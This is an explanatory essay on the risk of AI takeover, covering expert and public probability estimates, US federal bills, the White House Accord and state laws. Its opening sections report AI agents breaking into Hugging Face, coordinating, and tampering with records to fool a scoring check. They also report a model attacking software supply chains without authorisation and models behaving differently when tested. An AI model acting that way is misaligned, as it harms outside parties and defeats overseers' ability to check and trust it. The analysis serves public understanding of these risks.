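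Deployment can be more dangerous than testing in other ways. A company might let an agent use its bank account with little supervision. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and their good behaviour is then weak evidence of how they behave otherwise. Bad behaviour may be weak evidence too, if a model misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real, though Anthropic's edited transcript is a reason not to rely on that explanation. AISI's tests also give little reason to expect misbehaviour to disappear as models improve. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the outside code that programs rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

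A lasting takeover would also require a plan that continued for months or years. Claude's false police tip was a single act, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted for days and involved a division of labour. Grace's point that an AI with a short deadline has less reason to seek power is weaker when agents can pass their work on. Each agent at OpenAI had a limited budget, yet the project continued after many of them had finished. After 13 July, another group of agents found the message board and adopted one of the first group's methods.

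### Two readings of Hugging Face

Someone already worried about AI takeover would see the incident as the theory coming true on a small scale. When hundreds of agents with a pointless goal met an obstacle, they sought access and allies, and tried to tamper with evidence. No human told them to cooperate on this, and they went ahead after recognising that it was wrong. OpenAI had discovered a similar problem days earlier and had not fixed it.

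A sceptic could argue that OpenAI created almost ideal conditions for the incident. It told thousands of agents to hack things, gave many of them impossible tasks and left them a way to communicate. According to one OpenAI researcher, it had also trained agents to work together in some situations. The agents then spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some treated the loss of access as maintenance downtime and waited. On this reading, the remedy is better security and fewer impossible tests, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

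The sceptic explains well why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but less well why so many joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their test. An employee given an impossible task may fake the results, but few would burgle a stranger's office to find out how their boss checks them. Seeing the attack as an early bid for world power also goes too far, since the agents seem to have targeted Hugging Face only to get help with the test.

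The more surprising the incident would be if AI were fairly easy to align, the more it should change anyone's estimate. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to his premise that AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do. Suppose an incident like this is three times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. His 40% would then rise to about 67%, and his estimate of catastrophe from 5.1% to 8.6%. A sceptic who thought careless testing would produce such incidents almost regardless might judge it only 1.2 times as likely. The 40% would then rise to 44%, and the estimate of catastrophe to 5.7%.

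A fuller investigation could make these guesses less arbitrary. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs taught agents to behave this way, whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days Wijk and colleagues had.

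## How likely do researchers, forecasters and the public think it is?

Several of the best-known estimates of the danger are around 10%, but they refer to different events. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). A few months earlier, a panel of experts gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was rapid.

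Hubinger's figure is much more alarming. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54%, though he may expect it to fall after a dangerous few years. He also has in mind a worse outcome than a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which would leave more than seven billion people alive. Permanent disempowerment, which many surveys combine with extinction, might not kill anyone. Carlsmith's calculation ran to 2070, but many people who give a p(doom) don't mention a date.

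### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects regular forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, so the project is not just the work of people who expect disaster.

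The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these chances of AI causing one:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
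| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An overall estimate depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and thought them equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

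They thought a smaller disaster was quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 70%. They most often imagined cyberattacks, or AI errors in systems such as power grids.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report results that sound more frightening than LEAP's. They asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

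But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone. So these experts' 21.5% and the 1% or less given by LEAP's experts for the same period don't necessarily conflict. The 18 figures also can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI's help, for example, could come under more than one heading. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely.

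### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The figure that people quote most often is older. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They put three versions of the extinction question to different groups, chosen at random:

| What would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median | Mean |
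|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. Journalists can therefore accurately report the researchers' estimate as either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

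The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No researcher saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. People gave far lower numbers after seeing the odds of rare events.

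Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is fairly normal for a large survey of experts. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. If everyone who didn't respond would have given a chance below 10%, the share of all those contacted would be about 6–8%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much a survey's results can depend on who replies.

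The survey listed 11 traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, and researchers thought "take actions to attain power" was the least likely. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably did this in 2026.

### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether argument would bring people's views closer together. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation.

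At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 12% and 2%. LEAP later used the same threshold, and its experts' figure of 2–10% is no higher than the specialists' 12%. The two groups of experts are different people, so this doesn't prove that experts have become less worried, but it gives no sign of growing alarm.

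The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The two groups looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

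They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These outcomes include more than existential catastrophe, but much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage.

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's forecasts that could be settled by mid-2025, the two groups had done about equally well, so their short-term records give little reason to trust one over the other. Both had underestimated AI progress. This slightly strengthens the case for worry, since LEAP's experts think faster progress brings more risk. But forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI improves could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

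### What well-known people say

Individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% | AI destroys humanity within 100 years | June 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation; no period | 2023 |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | AI annihilates humanity; no clear period | February 2025 |
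| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years | December 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", loosely defined; no period | By August 2025 |

Grey and Segerie list most of these people's estimates. Such estimates are easy to misread, and Amodei's, for example, covers more than misaligned AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it in a passage about misaligned AI, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes more of his sentence, which also includes things going wrong with "people, organizations, nation states". His estimate of an AI takeover alone would therefore be lower, but he didn't say by how much.

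The numbers also change as people repeat them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99% rather than 99.9%, which lowers humanity's implied chance of survival from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". LeCun also says that any figure is a wild guess, but he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with both men, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't settle the question.

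Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger said Coxon was correct, but his own estimate covered the period to about 2036 rather than 2030. Their warnings soon became a political issue in Washington.

### Do specialists know more, or worry more?

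People who choose to think about AI risk may not be typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% that researchers gave to almost the same question in 2023. The difference between the questions and the large advances in AI in the meantime may explain part of the gap, but people who are already worried are also more likely to attend such an event.

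Selection can also bias surveys in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field. People who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to choose a career improving it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them, just as people who believe in astrology are probably more likely to study it. In the collaboration between sceptics and specialists, the sceptics discussed the arguments with people who took them seriously and still thought the risk was tiny, so ignorance can't fully explain the disagreement.

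Money could influence both sides. An AI company that warns about its own product makes the product sound powerful, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more. Companies that play down the danger may avoid costly rules and delays. LeCun has his own AI company, while some of the most pessimistic people sell books or run groups that need donations. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and he is still worried. These incentives don't show who is right, but a statement deserves more trust when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up his job, which suggests that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

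Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence if they have all read the same estimates. The problem is clearest in estimates from AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the researchers' questions. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models' training data probably included published surveys, so their answers are hardly independent.

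### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including prominent figures in the field such as Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei.

The statement did not show how likely its signatories thought extinction was. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who was 99% sure that humanity would survive could reasonably have signed. We also can't tell how many experts saw it and decided not to sign.

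In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but Altman and Amodei did not. The 2023 statement had not committed its signers to stopping development, and people who agree that AI could kill everyone may still think it is better to build it carefully than to ban it.

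### What the public thinks

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair conclusion, but people could believe this and still think the risk is small, since even something with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening "could potentially" happen.

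Polls get lower numbers when the wording is stronger. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. "Will cause the end" is a much bigger claim than the Quinnipiac poll's "could potentially threaten". Some of the difference may also come from timing, because the Quinnipiac poll followed the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from Anthropic's researchers.

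Many of these people may not be worried about an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

Jain (2026) comes closer to measuring probability in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who is struggling to pay for rent and medicine would use both choices on those problems. Jain thinks opinion could change quickly if the danger felt more real to people, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

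People can also be very concerned about a risk they consider fairly unlikely, just as a parent can be very worried about a child's operation while believing it will almost certainly go well. In the LEAP survey, members of the public put the chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%.

The evidence is clearer about what Americans want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

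Party loyalty may be starting to affect the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost the same, at 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so the technology alone can't easily explain the difference.

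Roser compared five American surveys, and in all of them more people were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. One such poll found that 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, the figure was 3%.

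Americans are not typical, however. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People who feel positive about AI may still think it is dangerous. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

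## How does the United States government judge the risk?

The American government has no single view of AI takeover. In the autumn of 2026, the president called it a hoax, members of both parties in Congress wrote bills to guard against it, and California already required AI companies to report some of the warning signs. Officials' statements about the danger are also a poor guide to what the law requires companies to do about it.

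The Senate began to discuss the subject seriously in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency to license powerful models, but Congress never created one. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. In July, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified, and Amodei warned that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks.

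### Congress hears a warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon published his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares by leaving. Several people who still worked there backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also said the company had no plan yet.

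These endorsements are better evidence than the resignation. Coxon's claim was about what the people building AI believe, and four months is a short time to learn what a whole industry thinks. Hubinger and Marks could describe their own beliefs, and they risked annoying their employer just before it sold shares to the public. They may be wrong about AI, but it is hard to argue that nobody inside the companies takes the risk of extinction seriously.

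In one week, dozens of the 535 voting members of Congress called for urgent action. Most of those who did were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously", according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and wanted Congress to deal with the risks more slowly and carefully.

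At least one senior Democrat didn't believe Coxon's warning. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a proposal for a special committee on AI, partly because other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn as much about the subject.

Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". In Congress, that phrase often means something much smaller than the eight billion deaths Coxon was talking about. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A politician can therefore support a law against catastrophic risks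 while thinking that human extinction is science fiction.

Congressional leaders did very little. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), and John Kennedy announced a "kill switch" bill. Senators told Stanciuc that none of this legislation was advancing (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

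John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was a partial exception. He was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wanted companies to test their models with government experts. On 16 September campaign groups wrote to Thune and his Democratic counterpart that the most advanced systems presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, not the companies.

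### The president's hoax and the president's accord

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, Donald Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg. Four days later, he dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared it to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. The same day, he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

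Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. One possible answer is that they think the danger is real. Trump's adviser David Sacks said instead that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the alarm. Neither man seems to have addressed the arguments about what goals AI systems might have or whether people could correct them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was also dismissive. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-written tweets. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had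 sued, and Michael said about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

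1. Controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The Accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The White House thus accepted that models might do this, which was hard to deny by then. That possibility is part of the problem that the takeover argument starts from, but accepting it doesn't contradict what Trump said about robots, since someone can worry about AI breaking into computers without expecting it to rule the world.

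The Accord created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump also signed an order that day renaming AI, which was binding on federal agencies.

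President Biden had also sought voluntary promises from AI companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven companies made safety promises in July 2023 and eight more joined them that September. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the first promises involved outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Accord is more specific about who should check what, but as with the Biden commitments, a company that breaks its promise breaks no law.

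On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report weakened the case for trusting companies to police themselves. Anthropic also warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses usually list even remote risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

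On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December it had set deadlines for the Accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that the six companies had also agreed to form their internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

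In November, Trump moved away from saying that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His policy changed much less than his language, because he still opposed making companies do anything substantial.

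The president's administration has been less relaxed in practice than he sounds. In June he signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A government may want to inspect models because they could help hackers or terrorists, so the order doesn't show that officials privately fear a takeover. But companies may pay more attention to how officials treat new models than to the president's posts.

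### What each bill assumes

The bills in Congress reflect different views of when the danger starts. Some would let the government act during an emergency, others before a company releases a model, and the strongest would cover models that a company uses only internally.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Power it would give | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Certain emergencies | Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down | Introduced in July |
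| Sanders–Casar proposal | Building advanced AI at all | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Announced in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | An evaluation that finds a model dangerous | A new regulator could block the model, but would not set binding safety standards | Put forward by Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | The government would have to approve the release | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
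| SAFE AI Act | Use of an advanced model inside or outside the company, or rapid growth in AI abilities | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of them is law. The kill-switch bill comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, who was cautious in September. Lieu says the country needs it to stop AI causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would help only if people noticed an emergency in time and the switch still worked. The switch would probably work on today's systems, but the agents at Hugging Face had reached private databases before anything stopped them. With a more capable AI that hid its intentions, both conditions could fail.

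Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, assume that nobody can make superintelligence safe enough to justify building it now. Their proposal is the closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It is also the only one in the table that would not depend on officials identifying dangerous models, though they would still have to decide what counted as superintelligence.

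The FRONTIER Act relies more on inspection. Its bipartisan July version would have required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered any developer that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that larger developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have had to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.

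ARI objected that this version would have overridden state laws immediately, although the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to get started. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and lets the government block models, which addresses both objections. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined the new one.

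The July bill's definition of catastrophe requires a single incident, so it fits a cyberattack or a biological weapon well but leaves out gradual disempowerment, which could happen without one. A company could pass every audit for catastrophic risk and still contribute to gradual disempowerment.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". By including that last cause, the bill treats loss of control as a serious risk. But requiring the risk to be imminent may undo much of the benefit, because an AI waiting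 for a better opportunity would give evaluators no sign of imminent harm.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. This makes more sense if the main danger is that customers will use a model to build weapons or break into banks than if the danger starts in the laboratory. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model, so OpenAI could have run the same experiment without applying for a licence.

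The SAFE AI Act would deal with this problem by having models tested before companies use them internally. Three members of the House, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and followed it with a draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would have to pay for harm to outsiders when their models did something unintended. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require companies to keep humans in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

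A weaker bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The bill would not slow self-improvement, but it would produce some of the information the government would need to do so.

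The SAFE AI Act does more to address recursive self-improvement than the other bills, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, its limits on automated research would begin in September 2028, slightly after Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, the technology they are meant to control. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the Act passed, but would have to recognise the emergency without most of the new evaluations.

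### Did the midterms change anything?

In September many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won the elections. They won and will take control of Congress in January. The majority decides which bills get hearings and votes, and the Republican leaders had shown little interest in holding any on AI. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had told Solender that AI should be one of the next Congress's top priorities. Democrats could also create the special committee on AI, though in September their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to.

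None of this makes a strong law likely soon. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new members take office, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Trump could veto a bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He opposes "any form of robust regulation". He might sign a weak bill, or accept a stronger one after a disaster, but a Democratic majority can't force him to.

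Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with cutting the deficit. The politics may be easier, since so many voters want AI to slow down. But the bills show that supporters of regulation still disagree about a lot, including whether the government should test models itself and whether it should try to stop companies from building superintelligence.

### What the states have made law

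The strongest American rules about losing control of AI come from the states. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. But he wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, according to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's review of the bill that followed.

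Newsom signed that next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for handling such risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not require permission to build or release anything.

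The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company worth $2 trillion, as some investors expect Anthropic to be, that is like a five-cent fine for someone with $100,000. Bad publicity would probably hurt more, which may be why companies must publish their plans.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is very similar, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that both laws count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls as incidents. The draft federal law in the comparison left this out, so the two states had come closer than Congress to addressing the fear that an AI might pretend to be safe.

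The Hugging Face attack, one of the clearest cases so far of AI agents acting outside human control, shows how hard it is to write such definitions. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody, so it may not qualify. The deception rule might apply, because some agents tampered with records of what they had done. But that rule covers only deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling a scoring program counts.

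California added to its AI rules again on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's warning, by enacting the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI. OpenAI supported the law. But at the federal level, Trump has signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI. Several House Democrats want to repeal the order, according to the Office of Rep. Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the administration can challenge the law in court.

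California has also turned to the courts. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". The state needs to prove only that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it, not that AI could take over the world. If California wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to keep their agents under control, whether or not their executives or the president believe in the larger danger.

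## How do other governments and international bodies judge the risk?

The closest thing to a shared official view of the danger is a scientific report that governments don't have to agree with. World leaders asked for it at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of those countries and organisations includes China but not the United States.

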